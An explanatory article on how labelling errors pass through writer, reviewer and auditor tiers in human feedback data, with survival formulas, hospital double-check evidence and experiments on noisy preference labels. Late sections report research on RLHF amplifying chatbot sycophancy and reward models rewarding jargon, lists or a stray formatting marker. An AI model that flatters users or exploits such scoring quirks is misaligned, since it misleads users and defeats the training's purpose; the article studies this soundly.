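# How errors pass through tiers of writers, reviewers and auditors in human feedback data

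## Who writes, who reviews and who audits

AI companies train their chatbots partly on human judgement. People write example answers for a model to imitate, pick the better of two answers, score answers one at a time, and draw up lists of requirements for grading. AI companies usually hire these people through outside vendors such as Mercor, Telus, Scale AI and GlobalLogic, which recruit and manage contractors. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that projects for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can include more than ten thousand contractors.

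People make mistakes and some cut corners, so vendors and AI companies pay other people to check the work. A *writer* produces the first version of an item, which may be a page of prose or a single click. A *reviewer* checks the item and accepts, corrects or returns it. An *auditor* checks a sample of items that have already passed review, to measure the quality of the work and of the reviewers. Each of these levels is a *tier*.

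An invented but ordinary example shows how an item passes from writer to reviewer to auditor. A user has asked a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The AI company's software gets two answers from the model and shows them side by side to a writer. Answer A is warm and well laid out, but its advice to go ahead is wrong. Answer B is shorter and includes a warning that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and strain the kidneys. The writer has five minutes, likes the clarity of A, marks it as better and types two sentences of justification.

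A reviewer at the same vendor opens the item and sees both answers, along with the writer's choice and justification. If the reviewer knows about the interaction or looks it up, they change the choice to B or return the item to the writer with a comment. If the reviewer skims the justification and finds it sensible, the item moves on with the error still in it and a second person's approval.

A senior reviewer settles the items on which the writer and reviewer disagree and rereads some of the rest. The ibuprofen item may never reach this person, because the writer and reviewer agreed on it.

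The item then joins a batch of, say, a thousand. The vendor's quality team, acting as auditor, checks a tenth of the batch and counts the errors. It can hold the batch back, send it for rework, or retrain or remove people whose work is poor. Once the vendor delivers the batch, staff at the AI company check their own sample and accept or reject the whole batch. If each team picks a tenth at random, the chance that neither checks the ibuprofen item is 81% (0.9 × 0.9). The item enters the training set as a record that A is better than B.

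Real pipelines merge some of these tiers and drop others. The AI company's own check can be quick. In a job ad for a product manager, AGI Data Services described a portal for "Level 1" quality checks on human-made data within two business days, so that data providers get feedback sooner and scientists get the data in time for training. The surviving error rate, meaning how many errors remain after the last tier, depends on how often each tier catches a wrong item and how often it spoils a correct one.

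### What the contractors make, and how it trains a model

The ibuprofen item is a *preference label*, a record of which of two answers a person judged better. Contractors also write *example answers*, complete replies of the kind the model should give, and assign *ratings*, scores for a single answer on qualities such as accuracy or tone. They write *grading lists*, often called rubrics, which set out what a good answer to a particular question must contain. One line for the ibuprofen question would be "warns about the kidneys". Leaving out that line makes graders misjudge every answer they check against the list, while a reversed preference label affects only one pair.

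Example answers train a model directly, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the training software adjusts the model to make the contractor's actual words more probable. Over many examples, the model learns the content, manner and mistakes of the contractors' answers. Preference labels can also train the model directly, through methods that raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. The older, less direct method uses the labels to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what people prefer.

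*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual mathematics. The reward model gives each answer a score R, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is modelled as 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))), so equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log(probability) over the recorded choices. Suppose the reward model scores B two points above A. A correct label, "B is better", has a probability of 0.88 and adds a penalty of 0.13. The writer's wrong label, "A is better", has a probability of 0.12 and adds a penalty of 2.13, so the next adjustment pulls A's score up and B's down. Finally, the main model produces fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model towards answers that score well, with a deduction for moving too far from its starting point. Ratings can also train a reward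 model, and a human or AI grader working through a grading list can supply the score instead.

Some of the same work is used to test models instead of training them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists model evaluation and model training as separate jobs, though both may consist of judging answers.

### Four pipelines on record

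Three years ago, Dai and colleagues at Peking University published what is still the fullest account of a tiered check on preference labels. They hired a local annotation firm, which tested about 200 candidates against the researchers' answer keys and kept the 70 who scored at least 90%. The crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe under 14 categories of harm, then ranked answers to the same question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The firm's quality team reviewed each finished batch to the researchers' standards and brought unclear cases to joint meetings, which were sometimes daily. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. At least two researchers had to approve a rejection. The researchers did not aim for full agreement, because the firm could not have afforded to deliver it and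 because it might have introduced their own biases into the data.

A batch could therefore pass with one in ten of its sampled labels in dispute, and the research team need not have seen the other nine-tenths of the batch. The 90% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Dai and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed with one another on only 69% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements. If two people each match a researcher on 90% of the same items, they must match each other on at least 80%, so the two rates cannot both describe independent judgements of the same raw labels. The firm's quality team may have corrected the batches before the researchers sampled them, or the researchers may have only checked whether they could approve the finished labels, which is a much easier test to pass.

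The researchers also tried asking for one overall preference instead of separate rankings. Their approval rate for the labels fell below 80%, and agreement among crowdworkers fell to 61.65%. Much of what an auditor counts as error can therefore come from the question the crowdworkers were asked.

Public information about current commercial work comes mostly from leaks. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, revealed that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations, without usernames, and rating and critiquing the replies. Among other things, they mark replies down for flattering the user or presenting the chatbot as a person. A week later Cox described a tier above such writers, drawing on further documents and interviews with contractors on various OpenAI projects. Reviewers in this tier check other contractors' work, write feedback, and look for signs that a writer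 has used AI, which neither writers nor reviewers are allowed to do. They must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", and must not tell the writer why they are suspicious. Removing people is up to the employer, Mercor, which told Cox that it takes contractors off a project once it confirms they have used AI. Cox does not report whether Project Lily itself has this reviewing tier, or whether anyone audits the reviewers.

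Google uses GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, whose reviewers judge the quality of answers from Google's Gemini model, as Android Authority noted. A union complaint put the group at around 1,800 employees who rate, label and train for Google's AI products, according to Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*. The employee at the centre of the complaint was a task lead on a team of "super-raters". Despite the title, a super-rater may produce data rather than review it. In *Research & Machine Intelligence*, an undated advertisement for super-raters, GlobalLogic asked for one to three years' experience and the ability to learn new projects quickly and deliver data to the "desired productivity and accuracy levels". Turing, another vendor, uses the more basic title "generalist rater" when recruiting people to evaluate Gemini. Overseeing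 quality is a separate job. In *Quality Lead for LLM Response Evaluations IRC277492* (2025), GlobalLogic sought someone with five to ten years' experience to oversee a team judging the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Neither GlobalLogic advertisement names the client.

Google's instructions used to require raters who lacked the expertise to judge a specialised answer not to approve it and to pass it to someone who knew more. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google told them to rate the parts they understood. In the ibuprofen case, a rater with no medical knowledge would now judge the layout and the tone, on which answer A wins, instead of handing the item on. The change removed this hand-off but left job titles the same. GlobalLogic's workforce is also not uniform, since at least seven subcontractors supply some of the raters.

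Review works very differently when there are few items and each takes hours to produce. Five specialists built the 172 tasks in *FINCH* (2025), a test of how well AI systems handle finance and accounting work in spreadsheets. Four created tasks and reviewed one another's part-time, while the fifth only reviewed, and read every task. Each task had one creator and typically two reviewers, who could send it back as often as they liked. About 40% of the tasks were revised at least once, and more than 20 tasks went through three or more rounds of checking. The team settled hard cases in regular discussions. It also used two AI models to flag possible problems, which a person always verified. The work took over 700 hours, or roughly four hours a task.

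These are test items, not training data, and no vendor could spend four hours on each preference label. Still, the 40% is a reason not to expect experts to get things right the first time. It is not an error rate, because reviewers may have asked for clearer wording as well as corrections, and a task that nobody revised may still contain a mistake.

### Mistakes, misreadings and gaming

The writer who marked answer A as better could have had several reasons, and the label looks the same whatever the reason was.

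It may have been an honest mistake by a writer who understood the task but didn't know about the drug interaction and had no time to look it up. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of workers had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those felt that it was often too little to do the task accurately. The survey reached 160 people in the United States through social media and worker networks, so its percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. A reviewer who knows more or has more time has a fair chance of catching an honest mistake like this.

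A writer may also misread the instructions. If the guidelines open with three pages on tone, a careful person may conclude that tone matters most and choose the friendlier answer to every medical question. A reviewer who learned the job from the same pages is likely to approve those choices. When several tiers overlook the same error for the same reason, a pattern known as correlated misses, adding another reviewer with the same guidelines helps little. One fact checker in Florida, who complained of instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of all poor or unusable work. That is one person's guess, but a Telus worker in the same study described training that covered only simple tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker described guidelines that did not cover the range of answers raters had to judge.

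The remaining possibility is that the writer was gaming the checks, which means meeting the measure that decides pay or standing without doing the work it stands for. If the vendor counts finished items and minutes per item, a writer can satisfy both counts by clicking A and pasting in a stock justification. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox about sometimes choosing at random without paying attention, and at other times picking the worst answer on purpose. Picking the worst answer is sabotage, and it is probably easier to notice, because the saboteur disagrees with colleagues far more often than chance would explain. Random clicking is harder to detect because, on a choice between two answers, it is right half the time and agrees with any other rater half the time, whereas the sincere crowdworkers in Safe RLHF reached 69% agreement on helpfulness. Distinguishing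 50% agreement from 69% takes several dozen items that both people have judged.

Time, expertise and a second look can reduce honest mistakes, and better instructions can reduce misreadings. None of these will stop someone who is gaming the checks, because that person already knows what the checks measure.

Outsiders can hardly tell how common each fault is, because vendors publish almost nothing about their error rates. GlobalLogic's advertisement for super-raters mentions accuracy levels but gives no number. A 97% target is public only because a GlobalLogic worker in Texas described it to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, and it doesn't show what accuracy was achieved. Nondisclosure agreements, which are widespread in the trade, keep most workers from saying more. The research teams are more open, but their figures, a 90% threshold for accepting batches and a 40% share of revised tasks, describe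 the checking. Neither team reports the share of items still wrong when the checking stopped. A buyer who wants that figure has to pay competent people to judge a random sample of delivered items without seeing the existing labels.

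## Calculating how many errors survive each tier

Three rates determine how many errors remain in a batch after review. The *error rate*, e, is the share of items that are wrong when they reach the reviewer. The *catch rate*, d, is the share of those wrong items that the reviewer notices and corrects. The *introduced-error rate*, f, is the share of correct items that the reviewer makes wrong, perhaps by overruling a writer who knew more about the subject.

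Suppose that 200 items in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, and that the reviewer fixes 60% of the wrong items and spoils 2% of the correct ones. The reviewer fixes 120 errors and misses 80. Of the 800 correct items, the reviewer spoils 16. The batch now contains 96 wrong items, an error rate of 9.6%. In general:

surviving error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The left-hand term counts the errors the reviewer misses, and the right-hand term counts those the reviewer adds. The surviving error rate becomes e for the next tier. A second reviewer who misses and adds errors at the same rates brings 9.6% down to 5.6%, and a third brings it to 4.1%. The third reviewer lowers the error rate by 1.5 percentage points, compared with more than ten for the first.

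Each added tier helps less because its reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct items to spoil. The error rate stops falling when reviewers introduce as many errors as they fix, or ed = (1 − e)f, which happens at an error rate of f/(d + f). Here that is 0.02/0.62, or 3.2%. Each tier multiplies the remaining distance to this floor by 1 − d − f, or 0.38 in the example, so no number of identical reviewers gets below it. Halving the introduced-error rate to 1% would lower the floor to 1.6%, while raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would lower it only to 2.4%. At the first tier, however, the higher catch rate would help more, leaving 5.6% of items wrong compared with 8.8% for the lower introduced-error rate.

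When the error rate of incoming work is below the floor, review raises it. If a team of pharmacists wrote the thousand items and got only 20 wrong, the same reviewer would fix 12 of those, spoil almost 20 of the other 980, and pass on about 28 wrong items. Factories face the same problem. *A Study on Overestimating a Given Fraction Defective by an Imperfect Inspector* (Yang and Chang, 2014) cites an earlier proof by Yang that inspection followed by rework always raises the defect rate when the incoming rate is below a certain threshold. A vendor that sends its best writers' work through its ordinary reviewers may be paying for reviews that add errors.

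Preference labels show the danger most clearly because there are only two possible answers. If a reviewer ignores the writer's choice, judges every pair afresh, is right 85% of the time and always overwrites the writer's label, the catch rate is 85% and the introduced-error rate is 15%. The formula then gives a surviving error rate of 15% whatever e was. The vendor has paid for the writer's judgement, but it has no effect on the final label.

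### When the reviewer can only accept or reject

Some reviewers have no power to correct. They pass an item or throw it out, and f now stands for the share of good items they wrongly reject. In 1975, Case, Bennett and Schmidt worked out the quality of goods leaving a factory whose inspectors make both kinds of mistake, under nine different policies for inspection and rectification. For a filter that discards whatever it rejects, the error rate among the items that pass is:

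e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

With the same numbers as before, 80 wrong items and 784 good ones pass, an error rate of 9.3%. This is slightly below the correcting reviewer's 9.6%, because a wrongly rejected item leaves the batch instead of becoming an error in it. Two more identical filters bring the rate to 4.0% and then 1.7%. As long as reviewers reject wrong items more often than good ones, each pass lowers the rate further, with no floor.

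Three filters leave the vendor with 766 of the 1,000 items, and 47 of the discarded items were good. Good items make up a growing share of what each filter rejects, reaching about 15 of the 35 rejected at the third. If stricter reviewers reject 20% of good items but catch no more of the wrong ones, three filters discard 390 of the 800 good items and leave an error rate of 3.0%, compared with 1.7% for the more lenient reviewers. These losses may also fall unevenly, since reviewers are probably most likely to reject a correct answer when it is unusual.

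A rejection rate is a poor guide to an error rate. The filter in the example rejects 13.6% of a batch in which 20% of items are wrong, so its rejection rate understates the error rate. When fewer than 4.8% of items are wrong, its rejection rate overstates the error rate. Yang and Chang describe a Korean maker of display backlights whose inspector wrongly rejected an estimated 0.86% of good units and missed an estimated 4.5% of bad ones. Those are excellent rates, but if one unit in a thousand is defective, about nine in ten of the units such an inspector rejects will be good.

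Most vendors prefer to return a rejected item to its writer than to discard it, which keeps all 1,000 items in the batch. The surviving error rate is then e(1 − d) + r[ed + (1 − e)f], where r is the share of returned items that the writer gets wrong on the next attempt. If the writer learns nothing from the rejection and r is 20%, 10.7% of the batch is still wrong. If the reviewer's comment reduces r to 5%, 8.7% is wrong.

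### When reviewers see only some of the items

Reviewing costs money, so vendors often review only a fraction of the work. If they pick a share s at random and correct what they find, the surviving error rate is e − s[ed − (1 − e)f]. Reviewing 30% of the example batch leaves 16.9% of it wrong. Reviewing 10%, the size of the audits that missed the ibuprofen label, leaves 19.0% wrong. An audit of that size removes few errors by itself, but it is useful for deciding what to do with the other 90%.

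Choosing the items well removes more errors. If the vendor can pick out the 30% of items that contain 60% of the errors, for instance by sending every medical question to a reviewer, the surviving error rate drops to 13.2%. Choosing items where the writer and reviewer disagree is riskier, because it misses errors that both of them made, like the ibuprofen label.

### Why another reviewer catches less than the first

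The calculations so far assume that each reviewer has the same chance of catching any error, whatever earlier reviewers missed. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes the usual expectation that if one inspector finds 70% of faults, two will find 91% and three will find 97.3%. Cymek adds that people who check the same work are rarely completely independent.

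The simplest reason is that some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors in a batch are easy, such as a justification that praises answer B beside a label that says A. The other half are hard, such as a drug interaction few reviewers have heard of. Every reviewer catches 95% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, which averages to the familiar 60%. Leaving introduced errors aside, the shares of the original errors that survive are:

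| Reviewers | If misses were independent | With easy and hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 28% |
| Three | 6% | 21% |

Of every 100 errors, the first reviewer misses 40, and nearly all of those (37.5) are hard. The second reviewer is equally able but catches only about 12 of the 40, or 29%. The third catches 25% of what remains. The vendor would need eight of these reviewers to leave as few errors as three would if their misses were independent.

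For any two reviewers, the chance that both miss an error is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across errors, which measures how far they tend to miss the same ones. In the example, the product is 0.16 and the covariance is 0.12, which together give the 28%. If the original reviewer is instead paired with one who catches 95% of the hard errors and only 25% of the easy ones, the covariance is negative and fewer than 4% of errors survive both. Each of the two still catches 60% on average, but together they miss far fewer errors than three reviewers who are all good at the same things.

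Real professions differ in this way too, though less clearly. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors and hazards, physicians were more likely to spot a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants more often checked the expiry date and chose the right syringe.

Nuclear engineers have a formula for this kind of dependence. Once an earlier action has failed, they put the chance that the next one fails at *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *k* is its ordinary failure rate and *a* is the degree of dependence. Their handbook offers five values of *a*: 0, 5%, 14%, 50% and 100%. The 50% level, which it labels high dependence, raises a 40% miss rate to 70%, which happens to be almost exactly the rate at which the second reviewer in the table misses what the first one missed. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP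 Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. They tried to estimate *a* from student operators on a reactor simulator. Eight pairs of actions gave values from 20% to 100%, each based on only one or two cases in which both actions failed. The formula's arithmetic is sound, but a vendor has to find its own value of *a* by counting how often a later reviewer misses a known error that an earlier one missed.

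### Where correlated misses come from

In annotation work, the most obvious source of shared errors is guidelines that every tier has learned from. Shared tools have the same effect. If a writer and a reviewer both look up lisinopril on a website that omits the interaction, the second search increases confidence without adding information. Similarly, two people who consult the same AI model can both repeat its mistake.

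Reviewers can also miss errors because they see the earlier verdict. A reviewer who opens the ibuprofen item and finds answer A already marked, with two sensible sentences in support, starts looking for reasons to agree. Hospitals call the equivalent a *primed* check, in which one nurse tells another what the drug and dose should be, and the second nurse confirms it. Rank makes this worse because junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

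Time pressure makes people skip the same steps. Zhao and colleagues found ten studies of why nurses omit double checks or do them badly. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, observers on children's wards judged primed checks "performative at best". One nurse explained that the dose was still right because it had been right on Wednesday. Rubber-stamping like this is a reasonable bet on any single day, but it lets the error through if the dose was already wrong on Wednesday.

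Cymek describes the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people searching for something rare, such as a tumour in a scan or a knife in a suitcase, miss it more often because they seldom find it. Later tiers see cleaner work, so their catch rate may fall for this reason alone. Airports counter the effect by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images, and seeded items in annotation apply the same idea.

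People may also try less hard when they know someone else will check, which psychologists call *social loafing*. It lowers a reviewer's catch rate on easy errors too, unlike a shared blind spot. *Lean back or lean in*, a study of people working with robots, notes that loafing becomes likely when nobody can trace the outcome to a particular team member.

### What hospitals and laboratories have measured

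The best measurements of paired checking come from medicine. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a drug before giving it, and researchers can plant errors and count how many the nurses catch.

In *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, in pairs, through 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair worked under both systems in random order, one in which a single nurse checked and one in which both checked separately. The nurses had 640 chances to catch a planted error. Single checks caught 66.3% and independent double checks 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, double checks would have caught 88.6%, so the pairs missed about twice as many errors as independence implies. The extra check removed only about a third of the errors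 that a single check would have left, and it took an extra five minutes for each set of drugs.

Detection rates differed sharply by experience. Among nurses with at least five years of experience, detection rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs, close to the 86.5% expected if the two checks were independent. Among less experienced nurses, it fell from 73.0% alone to 67.0% in pairs, a drop that could be due to chance. Loafing seems to explain much of this. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The procedure kept the two checks separate, but the nurses knew there would be another one.

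On real wards, nurses rarely check doses separately. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), by the trial's lead author, describes an earlier study in which observers followed 298 nurses through more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required independent double checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but only 1% of those checks were independent, and in 93% the nurses shared information as they went. The study found no link between double-checking and fewer or less serious errors. Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs and had no rise in errors, length of stay or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 children. Neither study was randomised. Nurses may double-check the more dangerous doses, which would hide a benefit, and data from a single unit could easily miss a small increase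 in rare harm. Still, the findings fit the trial and suggest that a second check adds little when the checker already knows the expected answer.

Other evidence is thinner but points to a modest benefit. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* recounts a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a 29% reduction that the researchers doubted was clinically important. In a simulation reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018), double checks raised detection but still missed many errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double checks work better than single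 ones. Only three of the studies explained how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so some of the disagreement may arise because studies counted different procedures as double checks. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year British programme, begun in January 2025, to develop and test a supported single check as a replacement.

A laboratory inspection task gave more hopeful results. Cymek asked people to find the letter E, hidden among Fs and visual noise, in blurred images made to resemble mammograms, which they sharpened bit by bit with the mouse. The 320 images contained only 36 targets, and people who worked alone found 39.8% of them. Others believed they were one of two inspectors, neither of whom could see the other's marks, and Cymek combined their results into pairs afterwards. The pairs found 70.9%, where two independent solo searchers would have found about 64%.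 Members of the pairs showed no sign of loafing. They did slightly better individually than the people working alone, although that difference could be chance.

The task helps to explain why the pairs did so well. The targets a person missed depended largely on where and how fast they moved the mouse, and several participants found each target, so there were few that everybody was bound to miss. A rater who has never heard of the lisinopril interaction will overlook it every time, whereas an inspector who overlooks a letter may well see it on another day.

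In Cymek's other experiment, the second inspectors saw scripted marks that they were told came from their partner. The marks were correct for three-quarters of the images and then stopped, leaving nine targets for the second inspectors to find unaided. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, and found an average of 3.1 of the nine targets, compared with 4.0. The difference in time was clear, but the difference in targets was not statistically significant. The pairs still found 67% of the nine, close to the 70% that the blind pairs found in the same stretch of images. One advantage of showing the earlier marks was that the second inspectors raised 0.4 false alarms each, compared with 3.8 for the first inspectors. Blind review may therefore raise the introduced-error rate while it reduces correlated misses, so a vendor should measure both.

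Visible verdicts had worse effects in earlier experiments that Cymek reviews. In a simulated chemical plant, where participants handled three tasks at once, those who could see a highly reliable partner's ratings did substantially less checking of their own. In another study, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable reader spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable reader did not. A contractor judging several qualities against a timer is probably closer to the chemical plant than to the quiet search for a letter. These results also suggest that reviewers will be least careful with the writers they trust most.

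Asking people to look for a particular error can matter more than adding another person. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, lists published catch rates from 15% to 95%. The lowest rate comes from a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for drugs meant for the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity, an improvement that required no extra tier.

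The remedies act on different parts of the calculation:

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Train writers better or clarify their instructions | Lowers e, the error rate before review |
| Give reviewers more time, or prompts for particular errors | Raises d, the catch rate |
| Require evidence before a reviewer overrules a writer | Lowers f, and with it the floor |
| Send reviewers the riskiest items | Raises the share of errors that anyone reviews |
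| Hide the earlier verdict | Reduces correlated misses, but may raise f |
| Add a reviewer with different knowledge and sources | Reduces correlated misses, especially on hard errors |
| Add another identical tier | Applies the same d and f again, mostly to hard errors |

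## What the surviving errors do to the trained model

A model can learn the right preferences even when a fifth of the labels in a batch are wrong at random, but it can learn a false rule when only 3% are wrong if those errors all favour the same kind of answer. The surviving error rate counts both kinds of error alike, so it is not enough on its own to predict how a batch will affect a model.

### Random errors weaken a preference

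Suppose that 80% of well-informed raters would prefer answer B to answer A, and that slips of the mouse then reverse some of the labels, whatever the answers contain. Let p be the true preference for B and ε the chance of a reversal. A label favours B either because the rater chose B and did not slip, or because the rater chose A and did. The recorded preference is therefore:

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

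With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this comes to 0.68. B still wins, as it would for any ε below one half, but by a smaller margin. To fit a preference p, the gap between the reward model's scores must equal the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)). The slips reduce this gap from 1.39 to 0.75, so reinforcement learning pushes the main model towards B about half as hard.

Strong preferences shrink the most. If 99% of raters would reject an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, the same slips cut the gap from 4.60 to 1.35. If the reward model adds up an answer's merits and faults, it would take four ordinary advantages of 1.39 each to outweigh the dangerous dose in clean data, but only two of 0.75 each in the noisy data. Each comparison taken alone still favours the better answer, but the reward model could now favour a dangerous answer because it is friendly and well laid out.

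Random errors also make labels less informative. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training without a reward model. It shows that randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the error in what the model learns by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at a 20% flip rate and 5 at 40%. This error is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so a vendor would need roughly 2.8 times as many labels to make up for 20% flips and 25 times as many for 40%.

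### Errors tied to a feature teach a false rule

Suppose that raters compare a polished wrong answer with a plain correct one, and 60% of them choose the polished one. The reward model fits their labels best when it scores the wrong answer 0.41 higher. With 100 such labels, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the result is hard to tell from a tie. With 10,000 labels it is one point, so the training data contain strong evidence for scoring the wrong answer higher.

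Such pairs need not be common. If they make up 5% of a batch and every other label is right, only 3% of the batch is wrong. The batch would just meet the 97% accuracy target that a GlobalLogic worker described.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Instructions that emphasize tone can have the same effect, and so can contractors who all paste in one chatbot's views.

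Some consistent errors are harmless. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shifted the whole rating scale, the resulting reward models scored almost the same on two standard tests. A rater who gives every answer one point too many doesn't change the order of the answers. Errors cause harm when they depend on how the answers differ.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such features in Skywork, a public collection of preference labels behind many open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was laid out as a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The team then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models trained on Skywork disagreed with the human majority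 on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. They disagreed on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked lists too. A preference for a feature in the labels is therefore not always an error, but a slight preference for jargon in the labels may have become a strong one in the models.

Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost undid only part of this, cutting the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

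*RM-R1* (2025) reports a starker fault in the same collection. In about 30% of it, mostly mathematics and code, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker and no accepted answer did. A reward model could get all of these pairs right by detecting the marker, without learning any mathematics. Each label might well be correct, so an auditor who checked them one by one would pass them all. To find the fault, the auditor would have to compare the accepted answers as a group with the rejected ones.

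Example answers have no losing answer beside them, so a model trained on them learns to reproduce the proportions in its data. If 5% of the example answers about drug interactions each contain a different error, no single error becomes likely. If that 5% all leave out the warning about the kidneys, the model will leave it out about 5% of the time.

### Optimisation enlarges the error

Raters who lean 60 to 40 towards a wrong answer can produce a model that gives it nearly every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any feature.

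In the ideal case, reinforcement learning multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βR) and rescales the results to add up to one. R is the answer's score, and β is the strength of optimisation, which is higher when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is smaller. If a model starts out giving a polished wrong answer 20% of the time and a plain correct one 80% of the time, and the wrong answer scores 0.41 higher, the share of wrong answers rises to 27% when β is 1, 66% when β is 5 and 94% when β is 10. Random slips leave the correct answer with the higher score, so the same optimisation increases the share of correct answers.

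Another method, best-of-N selection, generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. If every polished wrong answer outscores every plain correct one, the method returns a wrong answer whenever the N answers include one, so the best of 16 will be wrong 97% of the time. A starting model that never gives the wrong answer is safe under either method, because there is no wrong answer to multiply or select.

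Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N selection made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment supports the account of amplification, but it started from finished reward models, so it does not show how much of their bias toward agreement came from human raters.

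### What experiments with added noise have found

Most experiments have added random errors to the labels. For *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler at Google used DPO to train T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering users helpfully. They varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 50% and measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answer beat the starting model's.

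Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The flip formula predicts this pattern because the factor 1 − 2ε falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as noise rises from 10% to 20%, but from 0.2 to zero as noise rises from 40% to 50%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

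Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise mattered but the type did not. However, none of the three types they compared favours a particular kind of answer: uniform flips, flips concentrated on close calls, and errors from adding random amounts to the scores. They also treated the preferences of a larger model as the correct labels. That model was itself trained on the public labels, so any bias running through those labels counted as correct.

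A more recent experiment used newer models and compared ordinary DPO with a version designed to tolerate noise. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in a public dialogue dataset, on top of whatever errors it already contained. With GPT-5 as the judge, the win rates over the starting model were:

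| Model and method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, noise-tolerant DPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, ordinary DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, noise-tolerant DPO | 83.4% | 81.2% | 73.0% |

The same team trained reward models on the flipped labels and used each to pick the best of 20 answers. With Llama, the picked answers' win rate against the starting model's default answers fell from 80.0% with no added flips to 69.7% with 40% added. With Qwen, it fell from 63.4% to 43.9%, so the picked answers were worse than the default ones.

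An AI judge may miss the damage from errors tied to a particular feature of the answers, such as flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three earlier AI judges, including GPT-4o, chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

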